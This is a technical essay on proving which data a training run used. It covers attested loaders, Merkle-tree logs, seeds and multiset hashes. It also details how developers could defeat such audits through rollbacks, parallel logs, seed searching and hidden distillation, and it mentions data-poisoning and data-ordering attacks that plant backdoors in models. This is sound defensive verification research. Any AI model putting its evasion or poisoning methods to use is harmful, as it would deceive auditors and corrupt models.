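Suppose the developer changes the documents listed in record 2 after the run. Record 3 contains the hash of the original record 2, so the developer must also change record 3, every later record, and the hash of the last record, called the head of the log. Anyone who kept the original head can detect the change. If nobody kept it and it was not signed, the chain gives no protection, because a computer can rebuild even a 120-gigabyte chain in minutes. Xu and colleagues link their entries this way but leave anchoring the result on a blockchain to future work.

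Hash chains are also slow to check, because the developer has to supply every later record to prove that record 2 belongs to a log with a given head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead stores the entries in a hash tree that grows to the right. For a log of 80 million events, it gives a proof size of 3 kilobytes, compared with an 800-megabyte trace from a hash chain. The 894,000 batch records of the large run need a tree of 20 levels, so the hashes in a proof take at most 640 bytes.

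The root of this tree serves as the log's head, and it changes with every new record. An auditor who has two heads therefore needs evidence that the later log continues the earlier one, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof. Take the heads after three and after seven records. The developer sends five hashes:

- one for records 1 and 2 together
- one each for records 3 and 4
- one for records 5 and 6 together
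- one for record 7

The auditor computes the earlier head from the hashes that cover records 1 to 3, and the later head from the hashes that cover all five records. Both computations use the same hashes for records 1 to 3, so the developer cannot have changed those records in between.

Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody trusts the program that keeps the log. The program could write a false entry, and their auditors would detect only later changes to it. With an attested loader, the verifier has read the code that writes the entries, but still needs evidence that a given log head was produced by this code and not by the developer.

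### Signing the log inside the TEE

The loader can create a signing key inside the TEE when it starts. It puts a 32-byte hash of the public key and the 32-byte run identifier into the 64-byte free field of an attestation report. The hardware signs this report once, and the loader then signs each head with its own key. This is fast enough, because a 90-day run would produce a batch record about every nine seconds, and Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 signed events per second on one processor core.

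Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false log. Guo and colleagues consider this a serious risk because side-channel attacks have repeatedly leaked secrets from TEEs. Liu and Sharma limit the damage by using each key for only one record. The program derives the next key from a hash of the current one, and each record includes the public key for the next one. If the program has erased the earlier keys, someone who steals the key for record 500 can forge that record and all later ones, but not earlier ones.

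In the practical version, the paper's recording program is obfuscated software that runs on the trainer's own machine, without a TEE. Its security assumes that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer it. This is much weaker protection than attested hardware against a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive. The paper also describes a version without a TEE that uses a zkVM, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly.

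The loader doesn't need a signing key if it requests a new hardware-signed report over the log's head at regular intervals. Chantasantitam and colleagues took about a second to get signed evidence from the processor and GPU. At one report per 100 batches, this would add about two and a half hours to the whole run, even if training stopped for each report. On Intel machines, the loader can also extend one of the four running registers with the hash of every record. The register then contains a hash chain that no code in the virtual machine can return to an earlier state.

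On today's AMD machines, even this method depends on a secret key in the virtual machine's memory. Guo and colleagues point out that the virtual machine uses this key to communicate with the security processor that signs the reports. An attacker with the key could request a report over a false head. They propose a firmware change that would replace the key with a memory page only the virtual machine and the security processor can access. They could not change AMD's firmware, so their prototype uses a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, which they say provides slightly weaker guarantees.

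### Truncated, rolled-back and parallel logs

A developer can also mislead the verifier with authentic records, most simply by truncating the log. If the fourth batch contains data the developer wants to hide, the developer can hand over only the first three records and the head that the loader signed at that point, and every hash and signature will be valid. To make truncation detectable, the loader should end the log with a record of the total number of steps, and the verifier should treat a log without this record as incomplete.

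A rollback returns the loader to an earlier state. While running, the loader keeps the latest head in protected memory, but after a restart it has to read the log and its position in the data from the developer's disk. The developer can therefore stop the virtual machine after record 3, restore the disk to its state after record 2, and restart the machine. The loader then writes a different record 3, perhaps with other documents. This produces two valid logs with the same first two records, and the developer can show whichever looks better.

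Honest developers also restart from old checkpoints when machines fail, so a ban on restarts would be impractical for long runs. It is better for the loader to write a restart record that identifies the checkpoint and the last head before the failure, which keeps the abandoned batches in the log.

The developer can also run two loaders at the same time on separate machines and disclose only one log. Hardware signatures do not prevent this because, as Guo and colleagues say of their own scheme, each signed record proves only that "at least one execution" of the code turned the given inputs into the given outputs. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register one attempt per random number and reject the run if the trainer aborts it. This works for short academic runs, but a months-long run on thousands of GPUs would almost never finish without an interruption.

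A monotonic counter, which is a number in secure hardware such as a TPM chip that software can raise but never lower, helps detect rollback. The loader raises the counter with every record and stores the value in the record. After the rollback described above, the log ends with 2 while the counter stands at 3, so the loader refuses to continue. If the machine crashes between writing the record and raising the counter, the two differ by one without any cheating, so the loader has to allow for that. The counter does not help against parallel logs, because the second machine has its own counter. The developer also owns the chip and may be able to replace it.

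Sending the heads to someone outside the company gives stronger protection. One 32-byte head per hour adds up to less than 70 kilobytes over a 90-day run. If the developer rolls back past a head the verifier already holds, it cannot produce an incremental proof from that head to the new one. The developer can therefore secretly discard at most the batches since the last head, about 410 in an hour. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard system goes further and receives every record over the network during training.

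After receiving each head, the verifier can send a new random number for the loader to include in its next record. This stops the developer from preparing a long stretch of records in advance.

The developer might send different heads to different verifiers. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the heads they receive, or that the log's operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes how to link the histories of services that do not trust each other. Two rival AI developers could do this by adding each other's heads to their own logs. Neither could then change its earlier entries without contradicting the heads recorded in its rival's log.

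When the log is published externally, the developer must decide during the run which log is official. The developer could still train a second model in secret and release that one, so the verifier also needs evidence linking the released weights to the published log.

### The size of the log and what it reveals

The sample references take up most of the space. The other fields need about 200 bytes per record, or 180 megabytes for the whole run. The table is based on an assumed size of eight bytes for each reference and for each hash of a 32-token passage.

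| What the log holds | Size | Questions the verifier can answer from it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document reference | 120 GB | When and how often did the model see document *x*? | Order and repetition of all documents |
| Every sequence reference | 15 GB | The same, with an index from documents to sequences | Order and repetition of all sequences |
| One 32-byte root per batch | 29 MB | None without proofs from the developer | The number of batches |
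| One multiset hash | under 1 KB | Did the loader read the whole corpus equally often? | The number of passes |
| A hash of every 32-token passage | 120 TB | Does passage *y* occur anywhere in the run? | Potentially the text itself |

In the 29-megabyte version, the loader builds a small hash tree over the references in each batch and publishes only its root. The developer keeps the full list and can later prove that a document was in a particular batch. Proving that a document was not in any batch takes much more data. If each batch's tree is sorted, the developer needs one exclusion proof of up to 960 bytes per batch, or about 860 megabytes for one document. The leaves of these small trees also need salts, because someone could otherwise guess the references by trying all 15 billion positions.

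Developers often keep secret their data mixture, the shares of the training data that come from sources such as web pages, books and code. A list of references to samples can disclose much of this mixture even though it contains no text. If the corpus is stored source by source and the loader reads positions 2 billion to 3 billion four times but everything else once, the source stored at those positions evidently matters to the developer. A newspaper with an inclusion proof for one of its articles knows the article's position, and can look up how often the loader read it and its neighbours. Putting the leaves in a secret random order before building the tree hides the sources, but not how often the loader repeats each document.

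The passage hashes of Liu and Sharma would reveal far more. For tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the hash of the passage that begins at position *r* is

F(*r*) = *t*ᵣ·*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *t*ᵣ₊₁·*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *t*ᵣ₊ᴸ₋₁ mod *p*

where *a* is a fixed base and *p* a large prime. An outsider must know both numbers to hash a passage for comparison. Subtracting *a* times one hash from the next removes all but two tokens:

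F(*r*+1) − *a*·F(*r*) = *t*ᵣ₊ᴸ − *t*ᵣ·*a*ᴸ mod *p*

Someone with the hashes in order can try each of the 100,288 tokens in their vocabulary as *t*ᵣ and check whether *t*ᵣ₊ᴸ comes out as a valid token. If *p* has about 60 bits, a wrong guess almost never passes. The verifier could therefore reconstruct the text, so this kind of log is suitable only for data that the developer is willing to show the verifier. Their leaderboard stores the hashes for later searches in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can test for a match but does not preserve the order, so this calculation would not work on it.

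Anyone who reads a log containing only Merkle roots can still calculate the total number of training tokens by multiplying the number of records by the batch size. They can also tell how fast the cluster runs and when it breaks down from when heads arrive.

A developer that wants to keep the mixture secret can give the verifier only the roots and run an attested query program over the full log. The program checks the log against the published head and computes answers to agreed questions, such as how many tokens came from documents without a licence. Crosby and Wallach describe a related method in which entries in the tree carry attributes that an auditor can search with proofs. If each batch record included token counts by licence, and each inner node included the sums of the counts below it, the root node would hold the totals for the run and the verifier would not need to see any sample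 references.

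## What the commitment and the log add to a hash of the loader's code

A corpus root and a loading log require storage and engineering time, and the developer gives up some secrecy by providing them. A launch measurement takes almost no extra work, since the hardware makes one anyway, and it already fixes the rules the loader uses to pick documents. Whether the root and the log are worth adding depends on what the verifier wants to know. If two training runs differ in some respect but leave the same evidence, the verifier cannot tell from that evidence which run took place.

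The comparison covers four arrangements, each of which adds something to the one above it:

- Code hash: the verifier checks the loader's launch measurement.
- Root: the measured configuration also contains the corpus root, and the loader checks every document against it on every read.
- Seed: the configuration also contains a random seed, and a deterministic sampler turns the seed into an order of documents. The same seed always gives the same order.
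- Log: the loader also writes a record of each batch.

The table shows what the verifier can learn about a document *x*, assuming the hardware is sound and the loader follows its code.

| Question | Code hash | Root | Seed | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was *x* in the corpus? | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |
| Did the loader read *x*? | Unknown | Known only after a full pass | Planned | Known |
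| How often? | Unknown | Known only for full passes | Planned | Known |
| In which batch? | Unknown | Unknown | Planned | Known |
| Did the loader read anything from outside the corpus? | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |

### Two corpora with the same measurement

The launch measurement does not cover the corpus, which the loader reads from disk later. If *F* is the measuring procedure, a run on corpus A and a run on corpus B give

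measurement of run A = F(code, configuration) = measurement of run B

Suppose dataset A consists of the documents d0 to d7, and dataset B consists of eight stolen medical records stored under the same file names. The attestation reports for the two runs are identical, apart from nonces and other values unrelated to the data. The verifier therefore has to accept both runs or reject both, however carefully it has read the code.

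A code hash is still useful for claims that hold for every possible corpus. If the measured loader drops any document in which it finds a credit card number, the verifier knows that the filter ran on everything the loader delivered, whatever was on the disk. That may be enough for a rule about filtering, but the hash doesn't connect the run to any particular document, source or licence.

### Putting the root into the configuration

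The developer can make the two runs distinguishable by including the root in the configuration that the hardware measures. The verifier then computes the expected measurement from the code and the published root. A run on the medical records would need a different root, which would change the measurement. If the loader read the root from an ordinary file on the disk, the developer could replace both that file and the corpus without changing the measurement.

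The loader also has to check every read. A single check before loading, as in Dahme's training program, leaves room for a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues see the same risk in *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) because it hashes whole files. Atlas is a framework that produces signed records for datasets and models at each stage of development.

When the loader checks every read against the commitment, it can deliver only committed documents, so no log is needed to show that it never read a particular text. If the newspaper has a valid exclusion proof for its article, the article was not in the corpus, so the loader never read that exact text.

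Showing that a run read a particular document is harder. One run may read all eight documents while another stops after d0 and d1, and both have the same code, root and launch measurement. If the code shows that the loader makes only complete passes, the verifier can infer that a finished pass included every document once. But the hardware makes the launch measurement before the first read, so the measurement cannot show that a pass finished. The multiset hash that Chantasantitam and colleagues compute during a run provides this evidence, though it contains no information about individual batches.

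### Planning the order with a seed

For the small corpus, a seed might produce the order 6, 1, 4, 3, 0, 7, 2, 5, which gives the batches (d6, d1), (d4, d3), (d0, d7) and (d2, d5). Anyone with the code, the seed and the number of documents can compute this list before training starts.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that a model's owner outsources to a provider, relies on such a plan. Before training starts, the owner publishes roots for the starting model and the dataset, along with the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. The provider and a checking committee can then each reconstruct the same batch schedule.

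The seed can also depend on the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose

*s* = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ *r*)

where *r* is a 32-bit number chosen by the developer. Both the order of the data and the starting weights follow from *s*. If the developer changes one bit of one document, the seed changes and the new order looks unrelated to the old one. The developer therefore can't later present a slightly different corpus that fits the same order.

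The number *r* lets the developer run several experiments on the same data, but it also lets them manipulate the order to some extent. A random order has a one-in-a-billion chance of putting nine chosen documents in the last tenth of a run. There are about 4.3 billion possible values of *r*, so a developer who tried them all could expect to find about four such orders. Position can matter, since Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a document gradually fades after training on it. The developer cannot choose among orders if the seed includes a random number that the verifier issues after the developer has published the root.

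If data loading is fully deterministic, the sample references in the log are redundant. The record for the second batch would list positions 4 and 3, which the verifier could have computed in advance. The 120 gigabytes of document references for the large run could also be computed from the seed, the code and the corpus. The measured code guarantees that the loader follows the plan, and the log depends on the same guarantee, so a verifier who distrusts the code gains little by reading references that the code wrote.

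### What the plan leaves open

A plan gives the order of the batches but not how many of them the loader delivered. If the developer stops the large run after 600,000 of its 894,000 batches, the loader never reads about a third of the documents, roughly five billion, but the published seed is the same as for a complete run. A signed count of steps at the end of the run is enough to establish how many batches the loader delivered, and the log's closing record contains one.

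Restarts also make the plan ambiguous. Suppose the training program crashes at batch 1,700 and resumes from a checkpoint saved after batch 1,000. The loader then delivers 700 batches, containing about 12 million documents, a second time. Only the second reading of these documents can have affected the final weights, because the crash erased the effects of the first. A log with restart records lets the verifier count both the readings and the updates that survived.

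Developers may also skip data when training becomes unstable. Skipping 300 batches removes about five million documents. The decision to skip depends on how the model behaves at that moment, so it cannot be predicted from the seed. The same is true of a decision to change the data mixture halfway through because the model is weak at mathematics.

In the extreme case, reinforcement learning, there is no plan because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, which don't exist until it makes them. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol for that reason. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips they use. Shavit also sees no obvious way to commit to reinforcement learning data in advance. A log can at least record each attempt as the loader delivers it.

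All of these exceptions could fit in a small log. If the loader follows a fixed plan and writes a record only when it restarts, skips something or finishes, the records of a hundred interruptions, at 200 bytes each, take up 20 kilobytes. For a long run with a deterministic sampler, the developer could keep this log instead of the full list of references, although real samplers must be set up carefully to be deterministic.

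The full list is still worth keeping for convenience. To find the batch that contained the newspaper's article, a verifier with only the seed may have to compute the order of all 15 billion documents. Because the loader joins documents and cuts them into equal sequences, the verifier also needs the token length of every earlier document. Those lengths take up about 60 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the root does not contain them. With a log, the developer can produce the relevant record and a short proof.

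The log also contains the hash of each delivered batch. With the seed alone, a verifier can work out which tokens the trainer should have received in batch 500,000, but it has nothing to compare them with.

A seed does not protect the developer's secrets much better than a log does. Someone who knows the seed and the corpus's layout can work out the mixture of sources in every batch. Akgül and colleagues therefore describe a sampler with two modes, one that anyone can replay and another that hides which positions it chose.

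### From the delivered batches to the weights

On its own, a loading log proves what the loader delivered, not what the model learned from. A developer could run the attested loader on licensed books, throw every batch away, and train the model on medical records from another disk. The log would be exactly the same as in an honest run. Four premises have to hold before the verifier can use the log to conclude anything about the weights.

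*The trainer accepts input only from the loader.* The simplest evidence for this is a single measured virtual machine that contains both programs and whose code gives the trainer no other source of data. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.) uses this design. The session keys that the virtual machine shares with the attested GPU also stop the developer from swapping in another GPU later. The paper's formal security proof treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit and does not model an attempt to reassign the GPU. If the trainer runs in a separate virtual machine, it needs its own launch measurement and has to reject any batch whose hash does not match a record signed by the loader.

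This premise becomes much harder to support in a large run, where many machines share each batch. Each machine uses its part of the data to compute a gradient, which is a change to the weights, and the machines average their gradients. Gradients are therefore input too. A single machine without attestation could compute its gradient from the medical records, multiply it by a large factor and add it to the average without changing the loading log. Every machine that contributes gradients needs to be attested, as do the connections between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained on one GPU and left proofs of distributed training to future work.

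*The starting weights have a known history.* A developer can train on the medical records in secret and then begin the logged run from the resulting model. Shavit describes a version of this in which the developer reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh weights. He proposes generating the starting weights from a short seed with a public algorithm, so that the verifier can recompute them. A developer cannot hide a trained model in a 32-byte seed, because a model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes.

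A commitment to the starting weights is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues record one at the start of their ledger and describe the weights as random, but a hash of trained weights looks the same as a hash of random ones. Choi and colleagues point out that statistical tests for randomness are too loose, because an attacker can pass them with starting weights chosen to be close to a desired result. The premise must also cover the optimizer's state, because its running averages of earlier gradients can carry traces of earlier data. Liu and Sharma give their verifier the full starting weights and the starting optimizer state.

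Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so its evidence has to form a chain back to the start of pretraining. In PAL\*M, the report on a fine-tuning run includes hashes of the model before and after. The first hash should match the final hash in the pretraining report, and pretraining should begin from random weights generated from a seed. If a developer fine-tunes a model downloaded from elsewhere, the chain usually breaks at the download, and the log covers only the data used after it.

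*Neither the code nor the configuration contains training data.* The 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take up about a megabyte, so they would easily fit among the files of a virtual machine image with a full operating system, which can be several gigabytes. The loader could add them to batches while correctly checking every document it reads from the corpus. The launch measurement would cover the hidden text, but it is only a hash, so the verifier would have to search the image to find the text. A small image built from public source code makes this search practical.

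As a second check, the verifier can pick batches at random, tokenize their committed documents with its own copy of the tokenizer, and compare each batch's hash with the one in the log. It should not use the developer's transform code for this, since that code might insert the same hidden text again. If the 250 documents are in 250 different batches, the verifier has to check about 10,700 batches, or 1.2% of the run, for a 95% chance of finding one of them. Tokenizing that much text takes little compute compared with training on it.

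*The verifier knows the training objective.* The same batch can have different effects on a model. With a learning rate of zero, the model learns nothing from it, and if the developer reverses the sign of the update, the model becomes worse at predicting the text. The developer can give most documents a weight of zero, so that only a chosen few affect the model. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might hide an attack by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports.

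Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's predictions, is a more serious problem. A developer could train a teacher model on the medical records and then train the new model to imitate the teacher's predictions on licensed books. The log would accurately show that every batch contained books, but the new model could still learn some of what the teacher learned from the records.

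PAL\*M includes a hash of the training configuration in its evidence, and a verifier who has read the measured training code can check which settings the code uses. In Liu and Sharma's system, the trainer declares the update function, which turns the old weights and a batch into new weights, and the system replays randomly chosen steps to check whether the trainer used it. The system relies on the ability of two widely used training frameworks to store a training step in a form without hidden state, so that a replay has no side effects.

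The known objective and the seeded starting weights are the easiest of the four premises to support, because a verifier can check both from a modest amount of code. Restricting the trainer's input across thousands of GPUs is the hardest. If all four hold, the log shows which data produced the updates. The verifier can then link the log to a released model by comparing the model's hash with the one the trainer signed at the end. But the log does not show what the model retained, and a document that appeared once among 15 billion may have left no detectable trace.

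### Deviations after launch

The comparison so far assumes that the loader keeps behaving as its measured code specifies. Three of the researchers who built PAL\*M later questioned this assumption in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). They argue that attestation captures only the initial state of a TEE and whatever values the code inside reports. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running program can change its behaviour without changing its launch measurement. They point to known vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main libraries for training models, and in a common file format for storing Python objects.

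Requesting a new attestation report in the middle of the run doesn't show whether the code has changed since launch, because the report repeats the launch measurement. Intel's runtime measurement registers help only if software correctly measures new code before starting it, and an attacker who takes over a running program can skip that step.

A data loader is particularly exposed because the developer chooses everything it reads. A document could contain bytes that trigger a bug in the code that decompresses or parses it. The root doesn't protect against this if the developer included that document in the commitment. After taking over the loader, the attacker's code could deliver any text and sign false records with the loader's key.

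Still, if the loader hashes each document before parsing it, only committed documents can reach the parser, and the developer cannot later remove a malicious document from the corpus. A verifier who learns of the bug a year later can have an attested scanner search for documents that trigger it. Likewise, the developer cannot change log records undetected if they are covered by a head that the verifier received before the takeover. A launch measurement alone protects neither the corpus nor the log records from later changes.

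Chantasantitam and colleagues propose EVOLVE, a system that monitors a program while it runs. A modified compiler changes the program so that most memory writes and all calls whose target is not fixed in advance go through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor checks that only the requested operation writes to the output. It keeps four flags, which show that the operation started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden call occurred. The flags go into the free field of the attestation report with the input and output, and the verifier accepts the result only if all four flags equal 1.

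The researchers tested EVOLVE on decision trees and small neural networks that made predictions on a CPU. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The monitor cannot detect GPU writes, and the current design does not support programs that run on top of an operating system, though NVIDIA's drivers require one. EVOLVE therefore can't yet monitor language model training.

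The loader is a more realistic target because it runs on the CPU. Each monitored write took about half a microsecond, so one write for each of the 16.8 million tokens in a batch would take about 8.4 seconds. A 90-day run needs a new batch about every nine seconds. One core could barely keep up, but a developer could divide the work among many.

Even then, EVOLVE would check which code wrote the output, not whether the output was right. If a malformed document made the loader's own code write the wrong text in the correct place, all four flags could still equal 1. A short loader in a memory-safe language would probably give the verifier more assurance for less effort, because it would lack many of the bugs that such an attack needs.

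### Dependence on the hardware

The verifier relies on signatures from the hardware for everything it knows about loading, whether it has only a code hash or also a detailed log. Adding a root, a seed or a log therefore does not make the verifier less dependent on the chip maker. According to Shavit, hardware specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, which would undermine the loading log too.

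The Merkle root would still be partly useful if the hardware failed, because inclusion proofs depend only on the hash function. The verifier would no longer know whether the log records were true when the loader wrote them, but it could still test them by re-running some of the recorded training steps and comparing the weights. This test requires a log but doesn't require trusting the loader's signature.

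## Shuffling, parallel workers and restarts in real training pipelines

A seed can replace most of a loading log only if it always produces the same batches. Whether it does depends on how the loader shuffles, how many machines share the work, and what happens after a crash.

### How loaders produce an order

The simplest method is to shuffle the whole corpus at once. Google's data-loading library Grain does this in its recommended sampler, with a new order each epoch. It relies on a TensorFlow function that computes where a single item lands in a shuffled list without building the list. A verifier can therefore compute the contents of batch 500,000 without computing any other batch.

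Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, shuffles twice. According to NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the loader builds three lists:

- The document index contains every document once per epoch, in shuffled order.
- The sample index gives the place in the document index where each training sequence starts.
- The shuffle index puts the sequences in a random order.

In NVIDIA's example, a model trains for three epochs on five documents, numbered 5 to 9, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The document index begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8. Document 8 is 1,536 tokens long, so sequence 0 holds its first 1,024 tokens, and sequence 1 holds the other 512 plus the first 512 of the second copy of document 8. Sequence 4 holds the last 1,000 tokens of document 5 and the first 24 of the third copy of document 8. The shuffle index begins with 4, so the model trains on sequence 4 first.

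Document 8 appears twice in the document index before document 5 appears once, because the loader shuffles the three epochs together. The order also depends on the length of the run. With a fourth epoch, the loader shuffles a list of 20 entries instead of 15, which changes the order from the start even if the seed is the same. A developer who extends a run halfway through has to keep the old lists, or the model will train on some documents too often and others not at all.

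For the corpus of 15 billion documents, one epoch of the document index takes 120 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. To save time, one process builds the lists and stores them on disk, and the other processes load them. NVIDIA's documentation mentions a hash that identifies the stored lists, but no check of their contents. A developer who controls the disk might therefore swap in a list with a different order without changing the seed, the code or the corpus. An attested loader should record a hash of each list when building it and check the list against that hash on every load.

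Megatron mixes data sources without randomness. For each new sequence, it picks the source furthest below its target share. With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the first four sequences come from sources 0, 1, 2 and 0. The verifier needs these shares, the seed and the exact software settings. NVIDIA leaves one correction to the shares off by default because it would change the order of the data from earlier versions.

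A full shuffle is slow when the corpus is in remote storage, because neighbouring samples in the new order come from different files. MosaicML's Streaming library therefore first shuffles the order of the files, called shards, then divides them among buckets, and finally shuffles the samples in each bucket block by block. MosaicML recommends blocks at least ten times as large as a shard.

This keeps the samples from one shard close together. Suppose the loader divides the 1.83 billion sequences of the large run among 64 buckets and takes 32 sequences from each bucket for every batch. The default block then holds 262,144 sequences, so everything in one shard falls within about 8,200 consecutive batches, or less than 1% of the run. If the developer stores nine chosen documents in the same shard, the chance that they all land in the last tenth of the run is about one in ten, compared with one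 in a billion for a full shuffle. A verifier therefore has to consider both the seed and how the developer arranged the corpus on disk.

Loaders that read a continuous stream often use a shuffle buffer. Given eight documents, d0 to d7, and a buffer of three, the loader reads d0, d1 and d2, delivers one of them at random, and fills the gap with d3. The last document, d7, can be delivered sixth at the earliest, so the result is still close to the original order. If several processes fill the buffer at once, the order also depends on their relative speeds, and the same seed can give different batches, so the verifier needs a full log.

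### Parallel workers and changing numbers of machines

One process is usually too slow to prepare all the batches. Grain's *DataLoader guide* suggests a single process for quick experiments and more worker processes for real training. If the loader delivers whichever batch is ready first, the order depends on timing. If it takes batches from the workers in fixed rotation, the order is reproducible, but one slow worker can delay the others' batches.

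Large runs also divide each batch among many machines, and the number of machines may change when hardware fails. In the earlier example, one machine follows the order 6, 1, 4, 3, 0, 7, 2, 5 and delivers the batches (d6, d1), (d4, d3), (d0, d7) and (d2, d5). Two machines that take documents alternately from this list produce the same four batches. If the first machine instead takes the first half of the list and the second machine takes the second half, all four batches differ from the originals, even though the seed and documents are the same. They become (d6, d0), (d1, d7), (d4, d2) and (d3, d5).

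*Data Loader Design* for Levanter, a training library from Stanford, states the goal of keeping the batch order the same, as far as possible, when the number of machines changes. OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses one shuffle per epoch. MaxText, Google's open-source training code, includes a re-creation of this method that shuffles all sequences using a number derived from the seed and the epoch before dividing them among the machines.

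MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.shuffle* computes the sample order in Streaming from the shuffling method, shard sizes, number of buckets, seed, epoch and block size. By default, the number of buckets depends on the number of machines, and the block size depends on the number of buckets. A verifier who repeats part of a run on fewer machines will get different batches unless they copy the number of buckets and the block size from the original run.

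| Loader | Method | Effect of changing the number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core (NVIDIA) | Shuffles documents, then sequences | The shuffled order stays the same |
| Streaming (MosaicML) | Shuffles shards, then samples within blocks | The order changes unless the developer fixes the number of buckets and the block size |
| OLMo's method (MaxText) | Shuffles all sequences once per epoch | The shuffled order stays the same, but each machine's share changes |
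| Grain | Shuffles all records, with a new order each epoch | Each machine's share changes, and the loader may drop leftover records |

The leftover records in the last row come from an option that gives every machine the same number of records. With eight documents and three machines, each machine gets two documents and the loader never reads the other two. In a large run this skips very little data, but a verifier who expects every document exactly once will find a discrepancy.

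Each machine's loader loads only its own part of a batch. With 256 machines, each one loads eight of the 2,048 sequences and writes a record of those eight. A coordinating program can then combine the 256 records into one batch record with a small hash tree. Each machine's record needs to include the machine's number and the total number of machines, so that the verifier can tell if a record is missing.

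### How the order affects the model

Developers shuffle because training works badly without it. MosaicML warns that unshuffled data can cause a run to diverge or the loss to jump suddenly. (The loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces.)

An attacker can also exploit the order of the training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues slowed or stopped learning, and even planted backdoors, by changing only the order in which models received their data. A single epoch in a hostile order sometimes undid earlier progress. They tested much smaller models than today's large language models, so it is unclear how well such attacks would work in a run of 15 trillion tokens. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite later research which found that data order can also affect a model's fairness.

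The order of the training data matters for verification even if the developer doesn't want to harm the model. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which a developer rearranges documents, or creates new ones, so that each update moves the weights towards a target. With these attacks, a developer could train a model on stolen medical records and then construct a false training history that ends in the same weights.

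### Choosing the seed

The strongest ordering attacks need control over each batch, and fixing the seed in advance removes that control. But a developer who picks the seed can still try many seeds before fixing one.

Such a search can take very little compute. The developer can check whether a seed puts nine chosen documents in the last tenth of a run without training anything. A sampler like Grain's can compute each document's position separately, which helps the verifier but also speeds up a cheating developer's search. Nine out of ten seeds fail on the first document, so if each position takes a microsecond, one processor core can test all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds in about 80 minutes. If the sampler has to shuffle the full list for every seed and each shuffle takes a minute, the search takes about 8,000 machine-years.

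In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the seed depends on every document, which also prevents the developer from creating documents for a particular moment in the run. To construct a document that moves the model in a chosen direction, the developer would have to know the model's weights at that moment. But it must fix all documents before it knows their order, so it can't know the weights at any later step. The protocol can also set aside the last documents in the shuffled order as a validation set, which measures progress and isn't used for training. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy validation set.

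The 32-bit limit gives less protection than it seems to, because the developer also controls the documents. Adding a space to one document changes the seed for every value of the 32-bit number, which gives the developer another 4.3 billion orders to try. In a very small corpus, the developer does not even need to edit a document. Eight documents have only 40,320 possible orders, and on average more than 100,000 values of the number lead to each one, so the developer can get any order it likes.

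It is safer to include a random number *b* that nobody knows until the developer has published the root and the configuration:

*s* = H(root ‖ configuration ‖ *b*)

The verifier supplies *b*, or the developer and the verifier take it from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. If they use a beacon, they must agree beforehand which publication time to use. The configuration must contain everything that affects the order, including the block size, number of buckets and source shares. Otherwise the developer could search through those settings instead of seeds.

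The developer can still abandon a run before the first batch, blame a technical fault, and ask for another number. Ten attempts give it ten orders to choose from. If it uses block shuffling and has put its chosen documents in one shard, it has a 65% chance of getting them into the last tenth of at least one order. Abandoned runs should therefore stay on the public record.

### Recomputing a batch

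With the replayable sampler that Akgül and colleagues describe, a verifier could check the second batch of the small corpus like this:

1. It computes the order 6, 1, 4, 3, 0, 7, 2, 5 from the seed and finds that the second batch should contain d4 and d3.
2. It asks for both documents and their inclusion proofs. The proof for d4 consists of h5, h67 and h0123, and the proof for d3 consists of h2, h01 and h4567.
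3. It checks both proofs, tokenizes the documents and compares the result with the batch hash in the log.

A real batch contains pieces of about 17,000 documents. Their text takes up about 67 megabytes and their proofs at most 18.5 megabytes, so a random check of 1,000 batches requires about 86 gigabytes. A regulator can manage that much data, but the check may disclose more text than the developer wants to share.

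With Megatron, the verifier also needs entries from the three lists. To find the first sequence in NVIDIA's example, the verifier looks up one entry in the shuffle index, two in the sample index and two in the document index, which lead to documents 5 and 8. If the attested loader publishes a Merkle root over each list, the developer can prove these five entries without sending the full lists.

In the sampler's private mode, the developer instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that the documents come from the committed dataset and that the sampler selected them correctly.

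### Multiset hashes over a full pass

The multiset hash of Chantasantitam and colleagues avoids the problem of order altogether. For any number of reads, it is

MSH = ∏ h(*d*ᵢ ‖ *i*)^*m*ᵢ mod *q*

where *m*ᵢ is the number of times the loader read document *dᵢ* at position *i*. They use a 2,048-bit prime for *q*, but a small example works with *q* = 101. Suppose the hashes of the eight documents with their positions are

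| d0 | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 | d6 | d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 42 | 9 | 88 | 23 | 64 | 31 |

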